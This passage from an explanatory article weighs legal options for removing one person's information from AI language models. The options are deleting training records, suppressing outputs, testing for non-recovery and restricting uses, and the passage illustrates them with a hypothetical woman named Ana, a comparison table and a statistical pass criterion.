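| Delete her records before the next run | Moderate, mostly for finding them | Fairly easy with access to the training data | Small |
| Suppress outputs | Low | Easy for direct questions, hard for indirect ones | Moderate for one fact, large for a whole name |
| Reach a measured level of non-recovery | High | Possible, but depends on the questions and the baseline | Potentially large |
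| Restrict uses | Low for the developer, higher for users | Hard when people use a model in private | Very small |

Deleting records before the next training run avoids most of the expense of unlearning, because the developer was going to train a new model anyway. The developer needs Ana's help to find her account, and it has to keep an exclusion list so that its crawler doesn't collect her posts again. The list can hold coded fingerprints (hashes) of the posts instead of their text. An inspector can then search the training data for the posts, which is far more reliable than a membership test on the finished model. Luka's blog stays in the training data because the developer removes only what Ana wrote, though cases such as quotations are awkward.

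The duty does not change the current model, however. If the developer keeps each model on sale for a year, Ana's posts could stay in use for a year after her request, and longer if the developer has published the weights. Regulators can demand more when a company has built a model on improperly obtained data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Deleting a whole language model would be a disproportionate response to one person's ordinary request.

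Suppression works within days and covers facts that other people supplied. Ana can test it herself by asking about her divorce, and a regulator can try nicknames, descriptions and other languages. The experiments with ShadowBench suggest that some of these questions will still draw out the suppressed facts. The effect on speech depends on how narrow the developer makes the filter. Withholding the divorce when somebody asks about Ana the payroll clerk leaves the rest of Luka's story available, but blocking her full name also stops the model from discussing anyone else who shares it. The duty also needs an exception for people in public life, because otherwise a mayor who really had taken bribes could ask for the same protection as Hood.

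A duty to reach a measured level of non-recovery sounds more rigorous, but the regulator first has to decide what to measure. Suppose it requires that at most a share $p$ of attempts to learn a fact succeed, and wants 95% confidence. If the inspector makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds, the model passes when

$$(1 - p)^n \le 0.05$$

Meeting a limit of 5% takes 59 failed attempts, and meeting a limit of 1% takes 299. An inspector could run that many in minutes. But the result holds only for the kind of question the inspector asked, and a determined searcher would look for one that works better. The regulator would also have to allow for correct guesses, or a fact like Ana's sex could never pass the test.

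Meeting a strict limit could also damage what a model knows about other people, as happened when Sun and colleagues removed five invented people. A regulator could still justify this duty for a few dangerous facts, such as the address of a woman hiding from a violent former husband. The developer might be able to remove such facts with little harm to anyone else.

Restrictions on use leave both the model and Luka's blog intact, and they cover correct guesses as well as recorded facts. They mainly burden users such as the recruiter, who may have to keep records of how they used AI and why they rejected each applicant. A regulator can inspect those records, but not a question that the recruiter typed into a chatbot at home. The AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and will impose duties of this kind, but the amendment already in force postponed them to December 2027. These duties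 won't apply to a curious neighbour, and Ana's only real protection from one is a model that doesn't answer.
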